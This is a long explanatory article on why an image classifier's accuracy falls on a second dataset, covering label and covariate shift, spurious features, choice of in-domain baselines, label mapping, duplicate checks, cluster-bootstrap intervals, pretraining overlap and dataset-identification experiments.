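# Measuring and explaining the accuracy gap when an image classifier is tested on a second dataset

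## Why one accuracy gap can have several causes

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It learns to do this from a large collection of labeled images, called the source dataset. It usually scores well on images from the source dataset that it wasn't trained on, and worse on a second collection with the same labels, called the target dataset. The accuracy gap is its accuracy on the source minus its accuracy on the target, in percentage points.

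The gap matters to anyone who wants to use a classifier outside the laboratory, such as a hospital whose scanners and patients differ from those behind the source dataset. People often suspect that the gap means the classifier learned the wrong thing. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) asked how we can know that a boat classifier attends to the boat, since photographs of boats nearly always contain water. Water is a spurious feature if it accompanies the label in the source dataset but isn't part of what "boat" means and may be missing elsewhere. Reliance on such features is sometimes the cause, but the target dataset may also contain the classes in different proportions, or duller pictures, and either can produce a gap of the same size.

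### Accuracy is an average over images

Before training, developers usually divide their labelled images into three sets, as described in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019). They use a training set to fit the classifier's parameters and a validation set to monitor progress, and they keep a test set aside until training is over. The test set should share no images with the training set but should come from the same distribution, meaning the same population of images with the same probabilities. Accuracy on such a test set is called in-domain accuracy, while accuracy on images from another distribution is called out-of-domain accuracy.

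Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, write the error on a test set as a mean over its images, in which each wrong answer counts one and each right answer counts zero. Accuracy is one minus that mean. Every image has the same weight, so a class with many images counts for more than a class with few. Sorting the images by class makes this explicit. Let p(y) be the share of class y in the test set and r(y) the recall of that class, the share of its images that the classifier labels correctly. Then

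accuracy = sum over classes of p(y) × r(y)

Even if a classifier's recall on each class stays fixed, its accuracy can be anywhere between its lowest and highest recall, depending on the proportion of each class in the test set.

### What can differ between two datasets

A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting image x together with label y. It splits into two factors:

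p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The first factor is the class mix. The second describes what the images within each class look like, and a great deal hides in it. To pull a spurious feature out, let a stand for some attribute of the image other than its label, such as the background:

p(x, y) = p(y) × sum over a of p(a | y) × p(x | y, a)

The factor p(a | y) is how often each background occurs with each label, so spurious features belong to this factor. Pixel statistics such as brightness, contrast and sharpness belong to the last factor. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, use a more general version in which the label is one attribute among many. They define a spurious correlation as two attributes that are correlated in training but independent at test time, which does the most harm when one of them is the label. The choice of factor is partly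 arbitrary, since contrast could also be listed as an attribute, which would move it to the middle factor.

The collection procedure has no factor of its own because it can affect all of them. Castro and colleagues classify selection rules by what the rules depend on. A rule that discards noisy or low-contrast scans changes how the images look, and one that filters by disease changes the class mix. A rule that depends on both image and label, as a benchmark curator's may, can create an association that the population lacks. For example, if a curator keeps a photograph of a skin lesion only when the lesion is malignant or the photograph is very sharp, every blurred photograph in the dataset will show a malignant lesion, so blur will predict malignancy. Such an association can also arise when different classes come from different sources. According to *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers,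 and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), almost all the no-tumour images in the public collection it uses come from one source, so anything peculiar to that source's images is associated with the label "no tumour".

One common change is *label shift*, in which the class mix p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, because pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. The paper also shows that label shift doesn't change the recall for any class, since the classifier's output depends on the true label only through the image, and the distribution of images within each class stays the same.

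*Covariate shift* is a change in p(x), the images that occur, while p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. It normally excludes label shift, in which only the class mix changes. As Lipton and colleagues point out, the same cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic, so p(y | x) changes. But when the image fully determines the label, a change in class mix alone satisfies both definitions. A clear photograph of a dog shows a dog however many dogs the dataset contains. Changes in contrast or background also count as covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the term with dogs on grass in training and a dog in a raincoat against a dark background at test time. Because the term covers such different changes, attributing an accuracy gap to covariate shift doesn't identify what changed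 in the images.

Castro and colleagues define the narrower term *acquisition shift* as a change in p(x | z), where z is the patient's real anatomy (outside medicine, the scene in front of the camera). The same thing gives a different image because of the scanner, the resolution or the protocol. Castro and colleagues separate acquisition shift from covariate shift, which they roughly equate with a change in the population. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) instead counts acquisition shift as a kind of covariate shift, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners among the causes of covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues also formally define label shift with p(y | x) held fixed, whereas Lipton's standard definition holds p(x | y) fixed. The guarantee about recalls depends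 on Lipton's definition.

### Three ways to fall from 90% to 75%

In an invented example, a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into land birds and water birds is 90% accurate on the source dataset and 75% accurate on the target dataset. We can learn little about the cause from this 15-point gap alone.

**In the first case, the class mix changes.** The classifier recognises 95% of land birds and 70% of water birds in both datasets. Land birds make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target.

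- Source: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 76% + 14% = 90%
- Target: 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 70% = 19% + 56% = 75%

The classifier does just as well on each kind of bird as before. Computing both accuracies with the same class mix corrects the measurement. With the source's 80/20 weights, the target accuracy is also 90%, so there is no gap. Someone who needs better accuracy on the new mix can retrain with each image weighted by its class's new share divided by its old share, which is 4 for water birds and 1/4 for land birds.

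In the second case, the class mix stays at 80/20, but the target dataset's images are hazy, and their low contrast reduces recall for the two classes to 80% and 55%.

- Source: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%
- Target: 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 55% = 64% + 11% = 75%

When two datasets have the same class mix but the second has hazy images, reweighting the classes does not reduce the accuracy gap. The appropriate remedy is contrast normalisation or training on images of varied contrast. Normalisation can help only to the extent that the hazy images retain detail.

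**In the third case, more of the target's birds are in unusual places.** Class mix and contrast are the same in both datasets. The classifier has learned to use the background, so it is right on 95% of images whose background matches the label (a water bird over water, say) and on 35% of the others, which is worse than chance. The background matches the label in 11/12 of source images and 2/3 of target images.

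- Source: 11/12 × 95% + 1/12 × 35% = 87.1% + 2.9% = 90%
- Target: 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 35% = 63.3% + 11.7% = 75%

Accuracy is 60 points higher on images whose background agrees with the label than on images whose background doesn't. The share of agreeing images fell by 25 percentage points, so overall accuracy fell by a quarter of 60, or 15 points. Neither class weights nor contrast correction would fix this. The classifier needs training data in which background and label are not correlated, either from new photographs or from giving extra weight to the few existing ones where they disagree. In a real dataset, the 60-point difference would not prove that the background causes the errors, because birds in unusual places may also be harder to see. Proving it would require changing only the background.

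Recall by class distinguishes case one, where recall stays the same in both classes, from the other two cases, but it does not distinguish case two from case three. In case two, recall drops by 15 points in each class. It drops by the same amount in case three, from 90% to 75%, if the agreeing share falls equally in both classes and the 95% and 35% figures apply to each.

Correcting for the wrong cause can make a classifier worse. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction for label shift may badly damage a medical classifier's calibration (the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right) if the cause is a change in the images. They add that a change in image characteristics can move the distribution of a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence, the medical term for class mix. A clinic that sees more positive predictions than last year can't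 tell from that alone whether more of its patients are sick or a new scanner has changed the images.

### Real pairs of datasets mix the causes

Real datasets rarely differ in only one way. Castro and colleagues describe a plausible hospital case in which the source scans come from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and mostly older patients, while the target scans come from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines and patients in a different age range. Image quality differs between the two sets, and so do brain anatomy and the frequency of each tumour type. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) uses skin-condition images from consumer cameras in several US clinics as its source, and images from a tele-dermatology service in Australia and New Zealand as its target. Besides equipment, the study lists differences in population, disease prevalence and season. For its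 two chest X-ray datasets, it reports changes in technology and population, as well as a shift in behaviour due to unknown factors.

Spurious features also occur in real datasets. *SpurCon* (2026) uses skin-lesion photographs, some of which show a ruler. It also uses a dataset in which a spurious feature divides each class into two groups, which make up about 98% and 2% of the class in training and half each in the test set. If the feature agrees with the label in the 98% group, this change in proportions would lower overall accuracy from 93.8% to 65%, assuming the accuracies from case three.

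One cause can also contribute to another. In a toy experiment with two input features, *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (2025) found that class imbalance in the training data increased the classifier's reliance on the feature it was not supposed to use. An imbalanced class mix in the source dataset may therefore be part of the reason a classifier uses the background, in which case the accuracy gap can't be cleanly divided between the two causes.

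### Cross-dataset tests and the word "robustness"

In 2011 researchers seldom tested a classifier on anyone else's dataset, so Torralba and Efros ran the comparison on six datasets that shared the categories "car" and "person". For the classification task, they trained each classifier on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without, then tested it on every dataset. They reported average precision rather than accuracy. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with the object above images without it. For "car", classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the other five. A classifier trained on MSRC, a small dataset, fell from 68.4 to 26.8.

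Every test used 50 images with the object and 1,000 without, so the fall can't be due to a change in the proportion of cars. Torralba and Efros suspected the choice of images, photographers' habits, inconsistent labels, and the negatives, which are the images that represent "everything else". They measured the effect on scores only for the negatives, in a separate experiment on locating objects. When they replaced each test set's negatives with a pool from all six datasets, the "car" score for the SUN09 dataset fell from 67.6 to 53.8, while the score for ImageNet, a large collection of web images, rose from 60.5 to 65.2.

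Some classifiers scored higher on other datasets than on the one they were trained on. The "person" classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, helped by 76.7 on Caltech-101, an easy dataset. The size of a gap therefore depends on how hard the test dataset is as well as on the classifier. Torralba and Efros also put some of the blame on the training data. They argued that if a dataset's cars are all racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable method will learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is a car.

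Later work has mostly attributed the gap to the classifier's lack of robustness. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image model from Meta, trains a classifier on ImageNet and reports its scores on ImageNet-V2 (a later replication of the ImageNet test set), ObjectNet and other datasets as out-of-distribution robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the clearest reasoning for this interpretation in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They chose target datasets whose labels people had checked thoroughly, and argued that an ideal robust classifier should then show no substantial gap. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so the second set does not seem to be inherently harder.

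Having no gap is a fair standard for an ideal classifier, but a gap doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier's behaviour has changed. The bird classifier in case one has a gap of 15 points although it behaves the same as before on each kind of bird. Taori and colleagues point out that the gap can also mislead when comparing models. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on both sets, but its gap is 14 points rather than 5, so it would be judged less robust by the gap alone.

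## Choosing which in-domain accuracy to compare with

The accuracy gap compares scores on two different sets of images, so if the target images are harder to label, accuracy will fall even for a classifier that learned everything it should have. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, illustrates this with photographs of wheat. The task is to draw a box around every wheat head, the spike that holds the grain. The training photographs come from Europe, and the test photographs from North America and Australia. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are hard to tell apart, so a model might score lower on dense fields even if it had trained only on them.

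Some notation helps to separate the two effects. Let A(S→T) be the accuracy on target images of a classifier trained on source images, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)]

The left side is the usual accuracy gap. The first bracket measures the difference in difficulty by comparing classifiers that are each tested on the kind of image they trained on. The second is the accuracy lost by training on the source instead of the target, and only this part is due to the shift. In the previous section's example, accuracy fell from 90% to 75% on hazy bird photographs. If a classifier trained on hazy photographs gets only 80% of them right, because the haze has destroyed some of the detail, then 10 of the 15 points are due to difficulty and 5 to the shift. If the target images are easier than the source images, the first bracket is negative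 and the usual gap is smaller than the effect of the shift.

Taori and colleagues dealt with difficulty by looking at how well people do on both datasets. Koh and colleagues train a second classifier instead.

### Five in-domain settings

The *test-to-test* setting measures the second bracket directly. You train a second classifier on target images and compare the two classifiers on the same target test set. For a fair comparison, the second classifier needs as many labelled target images as the first had training images, and few people have that many. With fewer, the second classifier would be weaker and the shift would look smaller than it is. Koh and colleagues couldn't use this setting for any of their ten datasets.

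Their substitute is *mixed-to-test*. They replace some of the source training images with target images, keeping the total the same, and test on the remaining target images. The test images stay fixed, as in test-to-test, but the second classifier needs far fewer target labels. Because it has to fit both datasets, it may do worse on the target than a classifier trained only on target images, which again makes the shift look small. The comparison can also make the shift look too large. For the wheat data, Koh and colleagues split each photo session in half, so the second classifier was trained and tested on images of the same fields, taken with the same sensor.

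Most published gaps use *train-to-train* accuracy, which is held-out accuracy on the source dataset. It needs no target images for training, and one classifier supplies both scores, but it doesn't account for differences in difficulty between the source and target. This matters less when there are many interchangeable sites. The benchmark's wildlife dataset, iWildCam, has 323 camera traps (cameras triggered by passing animals), which Koh and colleagues randomly assigned to training or testing, so they had no reason to expect the test cameras to be harder. A benchmark with only five hospitals can't rely on that reasoning.

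To check whether a classifier fails on some subgroup, Koh and colleagues compare its average accuracy with its accuracy on the worst group. On a dataset of online comments, the two figures are 92.2% and 56.0%. This comparison needs only group labels. However, the worst group may be inherently harder, and the lowest of many noisy group scores will be below the average even if the classifier's true accuracy is the same on every group.

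The last setting is a *random split*, which pools source and target, shuffles them and divides them again. The test set then mixes both datasets, so difficulty isn't held fixed. Shuffling is also risky with photographs taken in bursts, because nearly identical frames end up in both training and test data. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) adapted DeepFaune, an open camera-trap classifier, to 28 classes of British wildlife. It kept each burst, along with any near-duplicates found by comparing images, on one side of the split.

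### How the setting changes the gap

For three of the image datasets, Koh and colleagues report both a train-to-train and a mixed-to-test comparison. The baselines date from 2021 and use models much smaller than today's, so the table is useful for seeing how the choice of comparison changes the gap, but not for judging how current models score.

| Dataset and score | Setting | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Gap |
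|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat, detection accuracy | train-to-train | 77.1 | 51.2 | 25.9 |
| GlobalWheat, detection accuracy | mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| FMoW, accuracy in worst region | train-to-train | 58.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| FMoW, accuracy in worst region | mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | mixed-to-test | 82.9 | 71.0 | 11.9 |

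Only the mixed-to-test rows isolate the shift, and in all three datasets they give a much smaller gap. For wheat the gap is about half as large. (The out-of-domain score differs slightly between the two rows because the mixed comparison uses only half of the test images.)

Scores from individual photo sessions show that how hard a session is and how much the shift lowers accuracy can vary separately. In one session from Kansas, the model trained on mixed data scored 73.5% and the one trained only on Europe scored 53.2%, so those fields are fairly easy for a model trained on images of them, and the shift lowers the score by 20 points. In Saskatchewan the scores were 78.3% and 77.1%, so the shift made almost no difference. In one Arizona session they were 48.9% and 17.9%. Koh and colleagues attribute the low scores there to strong contrast and to heads hidden under leaves, which hurt even the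 model that had trained on half of that session.

FMoW is a set of satellite images showing 62 types of building and land use. The classifier trains on images from 2002–2013, the target images date from 2016 onwards, and the score is accuracy in the region of the world where the classifier does worst. The two scores in the train-to-train row come from different regions. On the earlier images, the classifier did worst in Europe, at 58.4%, and scored 69.1% in Africa. On the later images, it did worst in Africa, at 32.3%. The row therefore shows a gap of 26 points, although accuracy in Africa fell by 37 points.

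The 22.9-point gap on Camelyon17 needs the most caution. The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained on three Dutch hospitals, used a fourth to choose between versions of the model, and tested on a fifth, which they picked because its slides looked the most different, largely in stain colour. Accuracy on the fourth hospital was 84.9%, so testing there would have given a gap of about 8 points. The in-domain score is also inflated, because it comes from new patches of the same 30 slides used for training. It doesn't measure accuracy on new slides, even from the same hospitals.

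For the mixed-to-test comparison, they moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. They think the resulting 82.9% accuracy is probably too low, since one slide is a small sample of a hospital. If so, the 11.9-point gap underestimates the accuracy lost to the shift. The gap is also noisy, with a standard error of nearly 4 points, because the standard deviations over ten training runs were 9.8 and 6.3 points.

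### Labels and duplicates

Two datasets rarely use exactly the same labels, so someone has to map one set onto the other, and the mapping can affect the measured accuracy more than anything else. Fergus tested the original DeepFaune on photographs from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project. DeepFaune has a single label for squirrels, whereas MammalWeb labels grey and red squirrels separately. DeepFaune's accuracy is 56.5% if only the exact species counts as correct, but 91.4% if the right group is enough. The British adaptation, DeepFaune-UK, scores 88.8% under either rule, so which classifier looks better depends on the mapping.

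The rule for giving credit needs to be explicit. In this study, a broad label counted as correct only if everything it covers belongs to the right group. The genus *Sciurus* therefore counted as "squirrel", but the squirrel family didn't, because it includes marmots.

Some purposes call for a stricter rule. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) tested classifiers that send alerts to rangers in Africa. It counted every label broader than the required one as wrong, since "mammal" wouldn't trigger an alert about a rhinoceros. SpeciesNet, a global classifier from Google, scored 53.0% under this rule. For a further 31.7% of images, its label was correct but too broad.

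Either rule is defensible, but the same one should apply to both datasets, preferably fixed before anyone has seen the scores. Merging the two squirrels in the target only would make the target task easier and shrink the gap. Labels that exist only in the source also need a rule. DeepFaune-UK classified 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species that doesn't occur in the MammalWeb test set. Excluding that label would probably have raised its accuracy, but it would also have made the task easier on the target than on the source.

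Both scores must also use the same unit, such as a crop or a whole photograph. DeepFaune-UK's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averages 0.991 over the classes on held-out source crops and 0.850 on MammalWeb photographs. This 14-point difference doesn't measure the accuracy gap, because each source crop is cut out around a known animal, whereas a MammalWeb photograph may be empty, or the detector that finds the animals may miss the one in it.

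Wrong reference labels lower both measured accuracies, and they create a gap if one dataset has more of them. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on both datasets, but 3% of the source labels and 8% of the target labels are wrong in ways unrelated to the classifier's own errors. Its measured accuracy will be about 87.3% on the source and 82.8% on the target, a gap of 4.5 points caused entirely by the labels. Checking a sample of the apparent errors by hand helps estimate how many are due to wrong labels. DeepFaune-UK predicted an animal in 848 MammalWeb photographs labelled empty. Fergus checked 48 of these and found that at least five did contain one. If that rate holds for the rest, nearly 90 of the 848 apparent errors were correct predictions, or about 0.4% of the whole test set.

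MammalWeb collected its photographs separately from the archive behind DeepFaune-UK, but the two overlapped. Fergus compared file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 test images, or 4.8%, were byte-identical to images in the archive. Of these, 954 were in the training split. The duplicates came from 25 of the 51 MammalWeb contributors. Removing every burst that contained a duplicate left 20,212 images.

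Removing the photographs lowered DeepFaune-UK's accuracy, with credit for the right group, only from 89.5% to 88.8%. Accuracy also fell for SpeciesNet and the original DeepFaune, which other teams had built, by 1.3 and 0.4 points. The removed photographs, mostly of pheasants and badgers, may just have been easier than average, so the fall isn't good evidence that DeepFaune-UK had memorised them. In general, copies of training images inflate accuracy on the test set that contains them, which hides part of the gap if that is the target test set and widens the gap if it is the source test set.

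A file hash misses any copy that someone has resized or saved again. For the African test set, Fergus added a perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to images that look alike. It flagged 7,042 possible near-duplicates of training images, but pixel comparison and visual inspection confirmed none of them.

### Model selection and repeated training

Developers train many versions of a classifier and keep the one that does best on a validation set, so the choice of validation set affects the gap. Koh and colleagues usually validate on a third group of sites, separate from the training and test sites. On Camelyon17 this gives the accuracies in the table, 93.2% in-domain and 70.3% out-of-domain. When they validated on patches from the training hospitals instead, the accuracies were 98.7% and 65.8%, and the gap grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points. On iWildCam and FMoW the same change moved the scores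 by little more than a point.

Choosing training settings using the target test images is a mistake, because the target is then no longer unseen. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this raises accuracy on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different surroundings. For the grass, outdoor and water photographs, average accuracy was 74.3% when they chose the settings on source data and 75.5% when they chose them separately on each test domain. When they had to use one choice for three test domains, the advantage shrank from 1.26 points to 0.72. They therefore recommend testing every trained model on several target datasets.

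Test data can also influence a design in less obvious ways. Fergus chose DeepFaune-UK's animal detector because it found about 97% of the animals in the MammalWeb images, compared with 84% for the alternative. Fergus acknowledges that this may favour the finished system.

Training is random as well, since the starting weights and the order of the images vary. On Camelyon17, the target accuracy of 70.3% is a mean over ten runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a single run could easily have given 64% or 77%. The mean has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to establish that a 22.9-point gap exists but too large to distinguish it from a gap of 20 points. When both accuracies come from the same runs, it is best to compute the gap for each run and then average the gaps, so that variation common to both accuracies cancels out.

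### Confidence intervals for the gap

Accuracy also varies with which images end up in the test set, and the number of images is a poor guide to how much. The Camelyon17 test set has 85,054 patches. If the patches were independent, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 70.3% would be only 0.3 points. But they come from ten slides, and patches from the same slide share a stain, a scanner and often a tumour. Photographs from the same camera trap similarly share a background.

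The remedy is to resample whole groups of related images, a method called the cluster bootstrap. For camera traps:

1. Draw cameras at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set.
2. Take all the images from each drawn camera, twice over if the camera came up twice, and compute the accuracy.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

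The width of the interval depends heavily on which groups of photographs are resampled. Fergus put the original DeepFaune's exact-species accuracy on MammalWeb at 56.5%, with an interval of 55.0% to 58.0% when resampling bursts and 39.9% to 71.5% when resampling contributors, who roughly stand in for sites. The choice also affected the comparison with DeepFaune-UK. When predictions got credit for naming the right animal group, DeepFaune led by 2.6 points, with an interval of 1.8 to 3.3 by burst and −0.2 to 4.6 by contributor. Its lead is therefore fairly certain for more photographs from the same people but uncertain for new sites, which are usually the concern when measuring an accuracy gap.

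For medical images, the group should be the patient, or the hospital if there are enough hospitals. Fergus resampled camera sites for two of the African study's three datasets, but had to resample bursts for the third because it doesn't record sites. The reported interval of 89.4% to 90.8% for the best classifier may therefore be somewhat too narrow.

For a train-to-train gap, each round resamples the source and the target separately and subtracts the two accuracies. In a mixed-to-test comparison, both classifiers are tested on the same images, so each round should use the same resampled images for both. An unusually hard camera then lowers both accuracies, and its effect on the gap mostly cancels out.

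Resampling data from a single target site cannot show how much accuracy varies between sites. On Camelyon17, accuracy differs by more than 14 points between the two hospitals that Koh and colleagues held out of training, and an interval computed from either hospital's slides alone would not reflect that difference.

### Pretraining and the meaning of "out-of-domain"

So far, "out-of-domain" has meant different from the source dataset. But most image classifiers now start from a model that someone else pretrained on a far larger collection, and the source dataset is used only to fine-tune it. A target dataset that differs from the source may still resemble the pretraining data. If the pretraining images came from across the web, which includes photographs, drawings, scans and satellite pictures, it's hard to name a kind of image that was certainly not among them.

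Yu and colleagues looked for this effect in models pretrained on ImageNet with its labels. They compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network to the source data, with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only its last layer. If a model's accuracy on the target came from the source data, fine-tuning should be more accurate than linear probing. On sketches it was, with 77.1% against 45.9%. On photographs from the same benchmark, which look much more like ImageNet, the two methods were about equally accurate, with 97.4% for fine-tuning and 97.7% for linear probing. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, fine-tuning was less accurate on average, with 65.5% against 67.9%. They conclude that on targets resembling ImageNet, much of the measured generalisation comes from the pretraining.

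That is plausible, though fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could also damage good general features, which would produce the same pattern even if ImageNet did not especially resemble the target. They recommend pretraining without labels, after which fine-tuning again does better (57.3% to 43.4% on OfficeHome with one such method). But this kind of pretraining still uses images, so it removes only the labels from the overlap.

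The camera-trap results support the same conclusion. Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune-UK on 10% of the training images and scored 88.7% on MammalWeb, compared with 87.9% using all of them, a difference within the variation between runs. A newer pretrained model improved results by 1.5 to 2.4 points, but gave no advantage on photographs from contributors with no known overlap with the archive. Most of the ability to classify images from new sites seems to have come from the pretrained weights. However, the duplicate checks in both studies cover only the images used for fine-tuning, not the much larger collections used for pretraining.

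Anyone reporting a gap should therefore name the pretraining data and the dataset that the target is "out of domain" from. If the target images have never been online, pretraining data collected from the web can't contain copies of them, though it may contain very similar images. The mixed-to-test comparison still works if both classifiers start from the same pretrained weights, since they then differ only in their fine-tuning images. A small gap in that comparison means that fine-tuning on the source instead of the mixture lowered accuracy on the target only slightly, but the classifier's ability to handle the target may come from pretraining rather than from the source dataset.

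## Finding out how the two datasets differ

Every correction for an accuracy gap assumes a cause, so it makes sense to compare the two sets of images before correcting anything. Counting the images in each class and tabulating image sizes and file formats takes minutes and is sometimes enough. Two more elaborate methods examine the images themselves: training a classifier to tell which dataset an image comes from, and running a series of statistical tests that sort the difference into types.

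### Naming the dataset

To build a dataset classifier, researchers take equal numbers of images from each dataset, label each image with its dataset's name, train on most of the images and test on the rest. If the datasets were random samples from the same population, accuracy on the test images would stay near chance, which is 50% for two datasets and 33% for three.

In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier has to identify which dataset an image came from. With twelve datasets to choose from, a simple classifier was right for 39% of images, against 8% by chance. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with modern networks on three very large web collections and reached 84.7%, against 33% by chance.

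The result surprised them because they had picked datasets that should be hard to tell apart. YFCC contains photographs that users uploaded to Flickr, CC captioned images from across the web, and DataComp captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy at telling them apart. A network with 7,000 parameters, far fewer than usual, reached 72.4%.

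Liu and He also ran a control worth copying. They drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 images in each, the network memorised its training images perfectly, but its accuracy on new images was about 33%, which is chance level. A dataset classifier that scores well above chance on new images must therefore be using a real difference between the datasets.

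A network trained to tell the two datasets apart may rely on an uninteresting difference. If the same camera trap supplies images to both the training half and the test half, the network can identify the dataset by recognising one patch of forest. Test images should therefore come from cameras (or patients) that are absent from the training half.

A difference in class mix can also reveal which dataset an image came from. In the invented bird example, land birds made up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. A network that recognises the birds could label every land bird "source" and every water bird "target", and be right 80% of the time even if the photographs were otherwise alike. Running the test on one class at a time avoids this. Torralba and Efros did so with cars cropped from five datasets, and their classifier still identified the right dataset for 61% of the crops, compared with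 20% by chance.

### The case for content

A network with 85% accuracy could be using the subject of the picture, or traces of how someone compressed or resized the file. Liu and He tried to rule out such traces by damaging all the images in training and testing. Accuracy was 80.2% with strong colour changes, 75.1% with heavy noise and 78.1% with heavy blur. It was 78.4% when they shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels, and 68.4% at 32 × 32. They concluded that low-level traces were not mainly responsible for the network's accuracy.

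Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Their hope was that the code would keep the content and lose the traces. Accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 77.4%, which they took as a sign that content matters more. (They started from 82.0% rather than 84.7% because they trained for about a quarter as long.)

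This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. If software enlarged a photograph and made it soft, the rebuilt version will probably be soft too. The small drop shows that the autoencoder preserved most of what the network was using, but not what that was.

Their other experiments are more informative. They replaced each image with a reduced version of itself and trained a new classifier on the result.

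| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Image rebuilt by the autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| Map showing the category of each region (sky, wall and so on) | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long caption written by a model | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
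| List of the objects present | about 52% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

The captions are the best evidence that the three collections differ in what they depict. A classifier given only the captions can't detect compression or resizing, unless the captioning model describes small images differently, which is unlikely. Its accuracy is still about twice the chance level. The captions suggest that YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, and that DataComp has more products, logos and plain backgrounds.

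The cues overlap, so the table can't be read as dividing the accuracy into separate shares for content, colour and so on. When Zeng and colleagues gave a network both the object outlines and labelled boxes around the objects, it scored 73.1%, no better than with the outlines alone. High accuracy with one kind of information doesn't limit how accurate a network could be with another kind alone.

### The case for resolution

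Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) observed in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the three collections contain images of different sizes. Images about 100 pixels across come mostly from DataComp, while CC is the most common source of images about 640 pixels across. A network needs inputs of one fixed size, typically 224 × 224 pixels, so software enlarges the small images and shrinks the large ones. Both operations leave faint traces that a network can use to infer the original size. This would explain how a tiny network can identify which collection an image came from more accurately than people can.

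Three networks trained on 10,000 images from each collection scored between 84% and 87%. Most of their mistakes were on images whose sizes are common in more than one collection. Three experiments then tested the explanation.

**Synthetic textures.** The trained networks classified 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels and 1,000 at 640 × 640. Depending on the network, they assigned between 746 and 831 of the small textures to DataComp, but only 226 to 260 of the large ones. They assigned 493 to 571 of the large ones to CC. The textures depict nothing, so size alone must have shifted the answers. This test doesn't show how much size contributes on real photographs, because a network has to choose a dataset for every texture, even one that looks like nothing in the training data.

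**Two-step resizing.** They shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 × 224, to give all images a similar recent processing history. Accuracy fell sharply, to between 68% and 72%, which is still about twice the chance level. Shrinking an image also destroys fine detail in the picture itself, such as small print on a product, and the experiment can't separate the effect of losing that detail from the effect of making the processing histories more alike.

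**Residual images.** They resized each image to 224 × 224 and back to its original size, then subtracted the result from the original, leaving only the detail that resizing destroys. Networks trained on these residuals alone scored between 88% and 89%, higher than on the photographs themselves. An image smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing when resized this way, so its residual should be nearly blank, which reveals that the image was small. But the residuals of larger images also carry some of the content, since they include the edges of objects and letters, and Zeng and colleagues reached 73% with outlines alone.

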